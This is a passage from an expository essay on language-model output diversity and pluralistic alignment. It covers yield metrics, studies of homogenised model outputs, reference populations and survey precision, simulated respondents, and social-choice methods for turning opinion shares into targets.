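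The fourth candidate is to cover the valid answers without specifying how often each should appear. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from matching a distribution, because coverage requires only that the model's support (the set of answers with a probability above zero) be wide. This suits someone who plans to generate a large batch and pick from it. Taken literally, though, the requirement is very weak. A model that gave the thief, the candle and the glacier in 0.01% of runs each would meet it, and a user would need about 10,000 requests on average to see the glacier. Coverage becomes a useful target once the developer fixes the batch size and counts the distinct valid answers in the batch. For most creative work, coverage measured this way looks like the best of the four targets, because the others need a list, a scale or a human sample that developers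 seldom have.

### Validity, uniqueness and yield

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues use three measures for this count. Validity is the share of outputs that meet the requirements of the task. Uniqueness is the share of valid outputs that remain after removing repeats. Yield is the number of distinct valid outputs in the batch. If a model produces 100 outputs, 90 are valid and 30 of those are distinct, then validity is 90%, uniqueness is 33% and yield is 30:

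$$\text{yield} = 100 \times \frac{90}{100} \times \frac{30}{90} = 30$$

Random text would score well on uniqueness, and one excellent story repeated 100 times would score well on validity, but both would have a very low yield.

The measure helps settle whether post-training reduces variety. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues gave base and post-trained models from three families 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and took 100 outputs each time. Given only a task description, the post-trained models had an average yield of 11.7, while the base models had 5.8 because fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid. With three examples added, the base models rose to 44.2 and the post-trained models only to 20.7. The base models were already capable of more variety, but they needed examples to produce valid answers.

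Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, also counted variety only among outputs that were good enough. On 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts, models trained on human preferences scored higher by this standard than base models, though they often scored lower on measures of variety that ignore quality. In the programming tasks, the preference-trained models' valid programs were more alike than the base models', but these models still scored higher because they produced many more valid programs.

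Yield depends on when two outputs count as different. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues counted any difference in the text, which works for short answers but would give a model credit for repeating a story with a character renamed. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For creative writing, *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) gives plot, genre and setting as examples of differences that matter.

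Yield also doesn't measure how often each story appears. The 90 valid outputs above could be 30 stories appearing three times each, or one story appearing 61 times and 29 others appearing once each, and the yield would be 30 in both cases. In the second case, a user who asks once and gets a valid story has a 68% chance of getting the same one as most other people.

### How alike models' answers are

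The best-known evidence of such repetition is *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues extracted about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100 of them, and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

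When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair, so asking several models may not add much variety. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two responses to one request share a topic and a format however different their ideas are, so it is unclear how much sameness a score of 0.8 represents. When they compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of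 Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and in 90.2% of the original responses they re-examined. They dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of two main groups of metaphors, because the rest of the responses contained many rarer ideas. They also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. Even so, the river remains the dominant metaphor for time in these responses. It is unknown whether people would use it as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small human comparison but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

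Other studies do compare models with humans, though the models are older. Eight of NoveltyBench's creators answered 100 of its prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most leading models they tested. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares human ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets, and the AI ideas were less varied in all of them.

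### Whether AI assistance makes people's work more alike

Repetitive models seem to lead to more repetitive human work on average, even though people edit, reject and add to what a model gives them. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from 28 studies with 8,214 participants. In the studies that measured variety, the ideas of people working with AI were less varied by 0.86 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

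Individual pieces of writing can improve while the set as a whole becomes less varied. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which evaluators judged individual stories more creative when writers had AI-generated ideas, but the stories were more alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites work by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with a post-trained model were less varied than essays written with a base model.

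For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. But participants decided how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may simply have relied on it more.

Their second test avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, towards a kind of text that none of the students had written. This happened even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

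Not every measure shows such a change. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI wrote essays that were 0.34 standard deviations better, with no significant change in length, readability or range of vocabulary. When they wrote without AI a week later, their essays no longer showed traces of AI text. This suggests that brief use has little lasting effect on how people write unaided, although the style measures cannot detect whether the students had begun to make the same arguments.

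### Variety in factual claims

Evidence about factual writing is more encouraging. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured what they call epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a model's outputs. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each, and split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. After grouping claims with the same meaning, they calculated

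$$D = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

where p_i is the share of claims in group i. If all groups are equally common, D is simply the number of groups. If a few dominate, D is lower, so it works as an effective number of different claims.

Diversity rose over about three years of model releases in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity of any model, at 2,621, but a simple baseline, the text of up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic, averaged 18.7% more, at 3,110. Models were substantially more diverse when given search results to draw on, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about national topics matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language.

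The rise is consistent with *Artificial Hivemind*, because Wright and colleagues varied the wording of each request, while Jiang and colleagues repeated the same one. A model can draw on more knowledge across different questions and still give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues' newer models fit this pattern, with an average similarity of 0.805 on repeated requests, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported. A higher D is also not always better, because it counts false claims along with true ones.

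### What variety offers someone who wants one story

A parent who asks for a good bedtime story and gets one loses nothing if a thousand other families get the same story. From this point of view, no user notices the benefit of variety across users, and a developer who gives up any quality for variety makes every user slightly worse off.

Many users, however, want to see several drafts before they choose. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark accounts for this with patience, the probability that a user who has seen one response will ask for another. A response that repeats an earlier one adds nothing to the score. Suppose one model always gives the same story, worth 9 out of 10, and another gives ten different stories worth 6 each. For a user with no patience, the models score 9 and 6. At the benchmark's setting of 0.8, where a user sees four or five of a possible ten responses on average, they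 score 2 and 6. The varied model scores higher once patience exceeds about one third.

Variety across separate runs matters most to people who generate many drafts independently and to companies that do so for their users. It matters less when a user asks for another story in the same conversation, because the model can see its first attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a different answer in this way can produce more variety.

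The other reply is that repetition matters to the culture as a whole, even when individual writers don't notice it. A teacher reading thirty essays or an editor reading a month of submissions does see it. *Echoes in AI* (2025) illustrates this with 100 continuations of a Franz Kafka short story, all by GPT-4. A plot element that seems inventive in the first continuation looks mechanical after it appears in ten more. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, worries about a longer-term version of this problem. Models tend to produce what is typical, so a society that relies heavily on them, and on models that learn from other models, could lose touch with less common knowledge.

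There is still little evidence of lasting cultural damage, since most experiments last only a session or two. But individual users have little reason to ask for variety that only other people will notice, so if it is worth having, the developer has to provide it by default. The objection still limits how the developer can do this, because it would be hard to justify giving the parent a worse story to make literature as a whole more varied.

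### What a specification could require

A minimum yield at a fixed quality threshold satisfies that constraint. For the lighthouse story, a developer could require that in 100 separate runs of the same request, at least 90 stories meet the threshold, that these include at least 30 distinct plots, and that no plot accounts for more than 10% of them. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the developer from raising the yield by accepting worse stories. Setting it close to the quality of the current model's typical story protects a user who reads only one story from a large drop in quality.

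The limit on the most common plot covers problems that yield misses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings of their metaphor requests, including one that told the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the effective number of different ideas did not rise significantly. This kind of change might bring a model within the limit on any one idea but still leave it short of the required yield.

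Other tasks need different numerical targets. For coloring problems with a known set of solutions, the developer can require the model to produce a certain fraction of them. For synthetic data, a minimum number of examples in each category, including the rare ones, would be more useful than a single total. Targets for generating hypotheses are harder to set because experts may have to judge which hypotheses are worth testing, which limits the batch size.

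Someone has to decide which outputs are distinct, and automatic methods make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to judge distinctness, and it agreed with human judgments on 79% of test pairs. A score of 31 against a minimum of 30 is therefore not a clear pass, and people should check a sample of the pairs before relying on the result.

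## Choosing whose answers count and estimating them

A developer who wants a model to match human opinion has to choose a reference population and then find out what the people in it think, because people in different places give different answers. For example, on Durmus and colleagues' question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, a model that reproduced the American answers exactly would have a TV distance of at least 0.42 from the Russian ones.

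### What researchers have covered so far

Wu and Bodhwani sort work on pluralistic alignment by what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments define success. The three kinds of pluralism are their answers to the first question. For the second, they distinguish a population taken as a whole, countries and regions, and subgroups that share traits such as age or religion. One national poll can supply several of these targets, such as one for the whole country and another for people over 65.

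Their review runs to October 14, 2026 and covers 70 works. Only 29 of them specified both a kind of pluralism and a real human population to compare the model with. Many of the rest dealt with individuals, invented personas or abstract values. Some of the 29 fit more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

| | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
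| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The two zeros in the top row matter most. No work in the review tested a model against the range of views that a particular country or group considers reasonable, even though a view can be mainstream in one country and unacceptable in another. Wu and Bodhwani suggest putting the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group accepts as defensible. The zero for steering toward an aggregate population is less informative because it depends on how they defined the categories. They also had no second, independent coder, and they present the gaps as limits of their search rather than proof that nobody has studied these problems.

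### Candidate populations

All of humanity seems like the impartial population to choose for a model that anyone can use. Nobody polls all of humanity, so a developer has to combine national surveys, and the result depends on how the developer weights each country. Suppose 30% of people favor A in a country of 90 million, and 80% favor it in a country of 10 million. Counting every person equally puts support at 35%, while counting the two countries equally puts it at 55%.

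A single country is easier to survey, and its citizens already make many decisions together. For a local question like car-free streets, the group to survey would be the city's residents. But a general-purpose assistant often can't tell which country or city a question concerns.

The model's own users receive its answers, and the developer can reach them easily. But if people who dislike the answers stop using the model, a target drawn from its users will drift toward the views of those who stay.

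One could instead count everyone the answer affects, on the principle that they should have a say in it. In the streets example, that includes shopkeepers, delivery drivers and commuters who live outside the city. Pollsters have no list of these people to sample from, and the choice of whom to include could decide the outcome, since adding the commuters might turn a majority for A into a majority for C.

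Experts know more about the factual parts of a question, such as how closing a street would change journey times, but they have no special authority on its value judgments. They make a good reference population when the user wants to know what a profession thinks.

A subgroup target preserves views that an average across groups would hide, and researchers need it to simulate that group. But it is estimated from the fewest respondents, and members of any group disagree with each other.

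The choice of whose answers count affects who is well served. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the responses. They then simulated letting a small group of raters pick one model for everyone. When the group came from only one part of the population, people outside that part tended to get a model they liked less. Models picked by a hundred white Americans suited the US population as a whole at least as well as those picked by a representative hundred, but suited non-white participants less well. No choice could please everyone, since even the most popular model was the favorite of at most 45% of US participants when they saw it beside three others.

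For a simulated survey, the research question determines which population to use. In other applications, the choice is partly political, and a survey can't establish who has the authority to make it.

### From a population to percentages

Suppose the city chooses its adult residents and hires a pollster, who must first word the question. "Should the city expand car-free streets?" and "Should the city ban cars from more streets?" describe much the same policy but may get different answers. The answer options matter too. If the pollster left out B (expand with exemptions), the 30% who prefer it would have to pick A or C, and if they split evenly, the result would change from 50/30/20 to 65/35. The pollster also has to decide how to treat refusals. Santurkar and colleagues left them out of their opinion distributions and compared them separately, so their percentages cover only the people who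 gave an opinion.

The pollster then draws respondents from a sampling frame, the list or method that determines who can be reached. A voter register leaves out residents who cannot vote, and a larger sample from it would still miss them. Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through an online work platform and report that their participants skew white, Western and educated.

Weights can correct an imbalance among the people who do respond. Suppose half of the city's adults are under 40, but only 20 of 100 respondents are. Of the younger respondents, 70% choose A, and of the older ones, 40% do. The raw share for A is 46%. If the pollster counts each group at its true size, the share is

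$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

After this correction, each younger respondent counts two and a half times, so a few unusual answers among them can move the result, and the survey is only about as precise as an unweighted one with 64 respondents. The correction also assumes that the 20 younger people who answered resemble the younger people who did not. Santurkar and colleagues' method can use the weights that pollsters supply, whereas Durmus and colleagues calculated each country's shares from raw counts of respondents.

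Opinions also change. Residents may see a car-free street differently after living with it for a year, so the developer should record the survey date with the target and plan when to repeat the survey.

### How precise the percentages are

Even a perfect sampling procedure leaves some random error. If a share p of n randomly chosen respondents gives an answer, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in that share, is

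$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 10% of 100 respondents choose an answer, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 respondents.

Sampling error is much larger for subgroups. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people by five age bands, two sexes and five districts leaves an average of 20 people in each of 50 groups. For a view that 10% of a group holds, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. There is also a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 respondents holds it, in which case the target would assign zero probability to a view that some of the group holds.

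Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small group's own figure and ignoring it. The statistician takes a weighted average of the group's share and the share in the whole population:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group share} + (1-w) \times \text{overall share}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here τ is the typical amount by which groups' true shares differ from the overall share. Suppose 20% of all residents choose C, but 40% of the 25 shopkeepers in the survey do, and τ is 10 points. The standard error for 25 people, calculated from the 20% share among all residents, is 8 points. That makes w 100/164, or 0.61, and the estimate for shopkeepers 32%. With 400 shopkeepers in the survey, the standard error would be 2 points and the estimate 39%, close to the 40% observed.

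The method reduces error on average across many groups, but it can make the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. If 40% of all shopkeepers do want C, the estimate of 32% understates a real difference. Wu and Bodhwani accept pooling for sparse groups as long as researchers state its assumptions. They also want researchers to report how many people each figure is based on, and to check that a finer breakdown reveals real differences rather than noise.

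### What the main datasets can support

Most developers rely on existing surveys. Four of the main sources record opinions. OpinionQA, from Santurkar and colleagues, collects Pew questions, and GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, is an international collection. The World Values Survey, which supplied 353 of GlobalOpinionQA's questions, also publishes individual respondents' answers, so developers can study groups within a country. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, which pairs descriptions of American subgroups with the distribution of each subgroup's answers.

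The datasets PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues, and Community Alignment, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), instead record which AI responses people prefer. For Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, people in five countries chose among four responses at a time.

| Source | What it holds | What it can support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 questions, 60 US groups | Targets for the US public and single-trait groups | US only, in English |
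| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 questions from two international surveys | National targets | Unweighted shares, no breakdown within countries |
| World Values Survey | Individual answers from dozens of countries | National targets and larger subgroups | Years between waves |
| SubPOP | 3,362 questions, about 70,000 pairs of subgroup and answer distribution | Training a model to predict US subgroups | US only |
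| PRISM | Ratings from 1,500 people in 8,011 conversations | Comparing what different people like in a response | English speakers only, one rater per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people | Learning how preferences vary across five countries | Few raters for any one prompt |

The datasets in the last two rows are large, which makes their limits easy to overlook. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one rater, which is too few to estimate a distribution. Community Alignment is much better, with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. But if five of ten raters prefer a response, the standard error of that 50% estimate is about 16 percentage points. A developer can use these datasets to learn how preferences vary across many requests, but not to get precise percentages for a single request.

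### Views missing from the options

Preference data has another weakness that more raters would not fix. Raters can choose only from the responses they are shown, which usually come from a language model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the data will show everyone choosing a secular reply, however many raters are religious.

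To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday requests, most of them written to express contrasting values, such as traditional or secular ones. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests freely. In English, the models' answers fell within a narrow range of values that included only 41% of the participants. When a model wrote a set of four independent responses, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that expressed traditional values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since different wording can express the same values.

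Asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" greatly increased the share of sets that included a traditional one, to 60%. The researchers also tested whether the options affect what a model can learn. They had an AI judge pick the response that best fitted a given value, then trained models on its choices. Models trained with ordinary options expressed the value hardly more than before, while those trained with the varied options beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge looked for the same value both times, so the difference came from the options.

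This method can still include only views that the model generates. Pollsters solve the problem more directly by first asking a small group an open question and writing the answer options from their replies. Any such method has to come before the main survey, because filtering or reweighting the answers afterwards can't recover a view that wasn't among the options.

### Using simulated people to build the target

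Surveys are slow and expensive, and small groups are especially hard to sample. One shortcut is to ask a language model to answer as a particular person, such as "a 70-year-old shopkeeper who votes conservative". A developer could simulate 1,000 such respondents in minutes. The idea became popular after Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that these simulations could reproduce broad patterns in US political surveys.

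Later tests have been much less encouraging. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer as real respondents to the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. The models at best matched the table on the American survey and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the international one.

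The simulated answers also depended far more on group membership than real people's answers do. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better in this respect.

Other studies describe simulated groups that are too uniform. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers came close to survey averages but varied less than people's answers. This uniformity often occurs together with exaggerated differences between groups. If a model gives nearly all conservatives one answer and nearly all liberals another, there is little disagreement within each group, and politics seems to explain almost all the variation in answers.

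Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would answer a question about the morality of sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russian respondents chose that answer, about the same share as among Americans. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. The model's predictions created a false difference between the two countries and removed most of the disagreement among Russians.

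Similar problems arise outside opinion surveys. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same questions are hard for models and people, using mathematics questions that students aged about 11 and 12 had answered. A mixed group of models matched the students poorly. Asking models to play particular kinds of student improved the match, but it was still far weaker than the match between two groups of real students.

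### More favorable results

Simulations predict the overall distribution of answers better than they predict individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues found that models reproduced the overall distribution reasonably well, and a developer building a target for a whole population needs only that distribution. But simulating people may be unnecessary for this purpose. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared two ways of getting a group's opinions from a model. When Anthropic's Opus model wrote out 30 simulated answers, the average TV distance from the real distribution was 0.325, not much better than the 0.363 from assuming that all answers were equally common. When it stated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.226. Some of the difference is unavoidable with only 30 answers, since even 30 draws from the true distribution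 would be off by 0.115. The models tested are also now old.

Training on real surveys helps more. Suh and colleagues trained models on SubPOP and tested them on survey topics absent from the training data. They measured error as a distance that accounts for how far apart two answers are on a scale. For the largest model, the distance fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. A fresh sample of real respondents would score about 0.031, so training removed around 40% of the avoidable error. They recommend such models for testing a survey in advance and for deciding which groups to sample more heavily, but "not as a replacement for human participants".

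Richer information about individuals can also help. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which simulations built on interviews with real people were more faithful. It also notes that simulated populations are still poor at reproducing how people's answers to different questions relate to each other. All of these improvements require data from people, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

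### The circularity problem

Suppose a developer trained a model to match the simulated Russian answers perfectly. The reported TV would be 0, yet the model would call sex outside marriage unacceptable in 74% of its runs, compared with 31% of real Russians. The developer would have trained the model to reproduce another model's stereotype of Russians, and couldn't tell this from the score. Asking a third model to check the target answers might not help either, because models often share the same errors.

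*Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that researchers can compare simulated answers with people's answers only on questions that people have already answered. The lack of a check is most serious for small groups that no survey covers, where simulation is most tempting. A developer who simulates such a group can't tell whether the result is right, and models may also have the least reliable information about these groups.

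Simulation is easier to defend as a supplement to a survey. A model trained on real answers can estimate the views of a group with few respondents from those of similar groups, much as partial pooling does, although its assumptions are harder to inspect than a single value of τ. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) starts from a small sample of human answers and tests how well a simulation recovers the answers of people outside that sample. The simulation did worse for some identity groups, so the developer has to test it on each group the target covers.

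Such a check can be small and still detect large errors. With 50 Russian respondents, the standard error for a 31% share is about 6.5 points, and the simulated figure was off by 43 points.

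## Turning people's answers into a target

A well-run survey can establish that residents are split 50/30/20 between expanding car-free streets broadly (A), expanding them with exemptions (B) and keeping current access (C). Showing that a model should answer in those proportions takes a further argument, and critics of matching doubt that there is a good one.

### Whether popular views deserve more weight

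Their main objection is that the number of people who hold a view is little evidence of how good the reasons for it are. Large majorities once opposed votes for women. Some of today's opinions also rest on false beliefs. Suppose half of C's supporters oppose more car-free streets only because of a false rumor that ambulances could not enter them. A model that matches the survey gives C in 20% of its runs, half of them because of the rumor. Ratto and colleagues add that some people have more authority than others to define what counts as valid knowledge, which affects what everyone else comes to believe.

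All of this matters a great deal if the model is supposed to inform people, though not if it is simulating a survey. Defenders of matching have three replies.

One option is to match people's answers only on questions without a known answer. This keeps the model from repeating the rumor when someone asks about ambulances, but the model will still match opinions based on the rumor, because "Should the city expand car-free streets?" has no known answer.

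Another approach is to filter out unreasonable answers before matching. Ratto and colleagues accept limits of this kind, based on safety and people's rights. A filter can remove a hateful view, but it would not remove C, which is a reasonable position that some people hold for a bad reason.

The best reply to the objection is to survey people after they have studied balanced material and discussed it, as in the deliberative polls mentioned earlier. If the 10% of residents who believed the rumor learned the truth and moved to B, the target would become 50/40/10 without the developer having to judge anyone's view. But deliberation is expensive, so samples are small. With 100 participants, the standard error on a share near 50% is 5 percentage points. Whoever writes the briefing material can also influence the result.

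Ratto and colleagues also suggest corrective weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily for reasons such as expertise or equity. Suppose 10% of residents have limited mobility and 80% of them choose B. Counting every resident with limited mobility twice would raise B from 30% to about 35%. The researchers acknowledge that such weights are policy choices that no statistical method can supply.

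### Adjusting the shares

If a developer excludes C, rescaling the other two shares gives the 62.5/37.5 target described earlier. This assumes that C's supporters would split between A and B in the same proportions as everyone else, which seems unlikely, since B is closer to what they want. If the survey had asked for second choices and all of C's supporters had named B, the target would be 50/50.

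Small minorities raise the opposite problem. Suppose 1 of C's 20 percentage points is a separate view, D, that the city should reopen its existing car-free streets to traffic. At 1%, D has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. A minimum share of 5% reduces that chance to under 1%. The other three views then divide the remaining 95% in their old proportions, which gives 48.0% for A, 28.8% for B and 18.2% for C. Each supporter of D now counts about five times as much as anyone else, and 20 such views at 5% each would use up the whole target.

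Equal weighting goes further and gives every listed view the same share, regardless of support. The shares then depend on how the developer divides the views. With A, B and C listed, each gets a third. If the developer splits B into exemptions for deliveries and exemptions for disabled residents, each of the four views gets 25%. The total share for exemptions rises from 33% to 50%, although no resident has changed their mind. A minimum share has the same weakness, because a small group can claim the minimum twice by presenting its view as two.

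| Adjustment | A | B | C | TV from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Exclude C and rescale | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Exclude C and use second choices | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Correct the rumor | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Weight the views equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.17 |
| Weight the views equally, with B split in two | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |

Under proportional matching, splitting a position into variants doesn't change its total share, because each variant's share equals the share of people who want it. If 18% of residents want one kind of exemption and 12% want the other, exemptions still get 30% of the target distribution.

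Adding a paraphrase of one answer can also change which answer an ordinary reward model ranks first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard reward training ranks answers, in effect, by how often each one beats a randomly chosen rival. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, so A ranks first. If we add a second wording of B that everyone likes slightly less than the first, the first wording beats the second every time and A 45% of the time, for an average of 72.5%. A still wins 55% of its comparisons, so it drops to second place. This could easily happen in practice, since language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

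*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a near-copy of an answer should barely change any answer's reward. Halpern and colleagues describe one way to achieve this, which is to give an answer less weight when it has many close neighbors. The developer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

### Letting a random resident decide

Matching the survey's shares amounts to letting a randomly chosen resident decide, a method economists call random dictatorship. It gives every resident an equal chance of deciding and gives nobody a reason to lie about their views. These advantages don't depend on whether popular views are right.

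Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that the proportional draw is nearly the only strategy-proof method. In Gibbard's setting, voters rank the options without ties, and a method turns the rankings into a lottery, which gives each option a probability. A method is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a lottery they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Suppose there are at least three options, and the method never picks an option when everyone ranks the same other option above it. Then every strategy-proof method gives each voter a fixed chance of being the one who decides. If all voters must have the same chance, the proportional draw is the only such method.

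The draw rewards honesty because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. A voter should therefore always put their true favorite first. If the most popular answer won instead, C's supporters might name B to stop A, since their 20% would bring B level with A at 50%. In a random draw, doing this would leave A's chance at 50% and cut C's from 20% to zero.

People who answer a poll about streets have little reason to lie today. They would have more if they knew that their answers would steer a model that millions of people use. (Random dictatorship wouldn't stop a campaign from flooding an open poll with extra respondents, so the developer would still have to control the sample.)

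The ban on ties is restrictive, since many residents might be equally happy with A and B. In *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting methods that use chance, Brandt (2017) reports that no extension of random dictatorship to tied rankings keeps both its efficiency and its resistance to manipulation. Gibbard did not see the theorem as good news. He lists drawing a ballot from a hat among his "unattractive" examples and calls methods of this type "grossly defective" for making community decisions. Brandt is much more positive about random dictatorship, because the version with equal chances is so fair.

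### The compromise that nobody ranks first

Gibbard's low opinion is easier to understand when a good compromise is available. Suppose a city has to decide what to do with an empty lot. Forty percent of residents want a park, 35% want a playground and 25% want a market. Each group scores its favorite 10 and the other two 0, but everyone would give 8 to a small square with some of each.

Proportional draws never pick the square, because it is nobody's favorite. The average score is

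$$10 \times (0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2) = 3.45$$

Even the largest group can expect only 4, so every resident would be better off with the square, which guarantees 8. Gibbard used a similar case to prove a second result. If a method is strategy-proof and never chooses a lottery when everyone prefers another, it must be an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same person always decides. A developer who wants to treat people equally therefore can't guarantee both that no one gains by lying and that the method will choose a compromise everyone prefers.

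Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, give up some of the honesty. One of the methods they study, the Nash Lottery, asks voters to rate each option and picks the probabilities that maximize

$$\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_x r_{ix}\, p_x\Big)$$

where r_ix is voter i's rating of option x and p_x is the probability of choosing x. The inner sum is the score that voter i can expect. Because of the logarithm, doubling a low score counts as much as doubling a high one, so the method never leaves a group with nothing. If the city considers only the park, the playground and the market, the result is the familiar 40/35/25 draw. If it adds the square, the square wins with certainty, and would do so even if everyone scored it as low as 4.

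However, people can now sometimes gain by lying. If the park group claimed the square was worth 0 to them while everyone else told the truth, the method would choose the park 40% of the time and the square 60% of the time. The park group would then average 8.8 instead of 8. If all three groups tried this, they would return to the 40/35/25 draw and all be worse off. Heitzig and Simmons prove that strategic voters in such a situation still end up with the compromise.

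They also designed a second method, in which people commit to a compromise provided enough others do. They compared both methods with others in over 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale where 0% is a voter's least preferred option and 100% their favorite, average satisfaction was 57% for the random ballot, about 67% for most majority-style methods and 61% for both of their methods, so supporting compromise recovered part of the satisfaction lost with proportional draws.

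None of these methods can find the square unless someone has put it on the list, just as a survey cannot detect a view missing from its options.

### Majorities, the worst-off and consensus

Majority choice can mean giving the answer that the most people name first. For the empty lot, that is always the park, which averages 4 and leaves 60% of residents with nothing. Majority choice can also mean choosing the option that wins every head-to-head vote. Here that is the compromise, the square, which beats the park by 60 to 40, the playground by 65 to 35 and the market by 75 to 25.

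With only two options, majority choice satisfies more people on average than a proportional draw. In Brandt's example, two of three people prefer the same option, so majority choice satisfies two thirds of them, while a proportional draw satisfies five ninths on average. But over many decisions, a group with 49% support on every question would lose every time under majority choice, while proportional draws would let it win about half the time.

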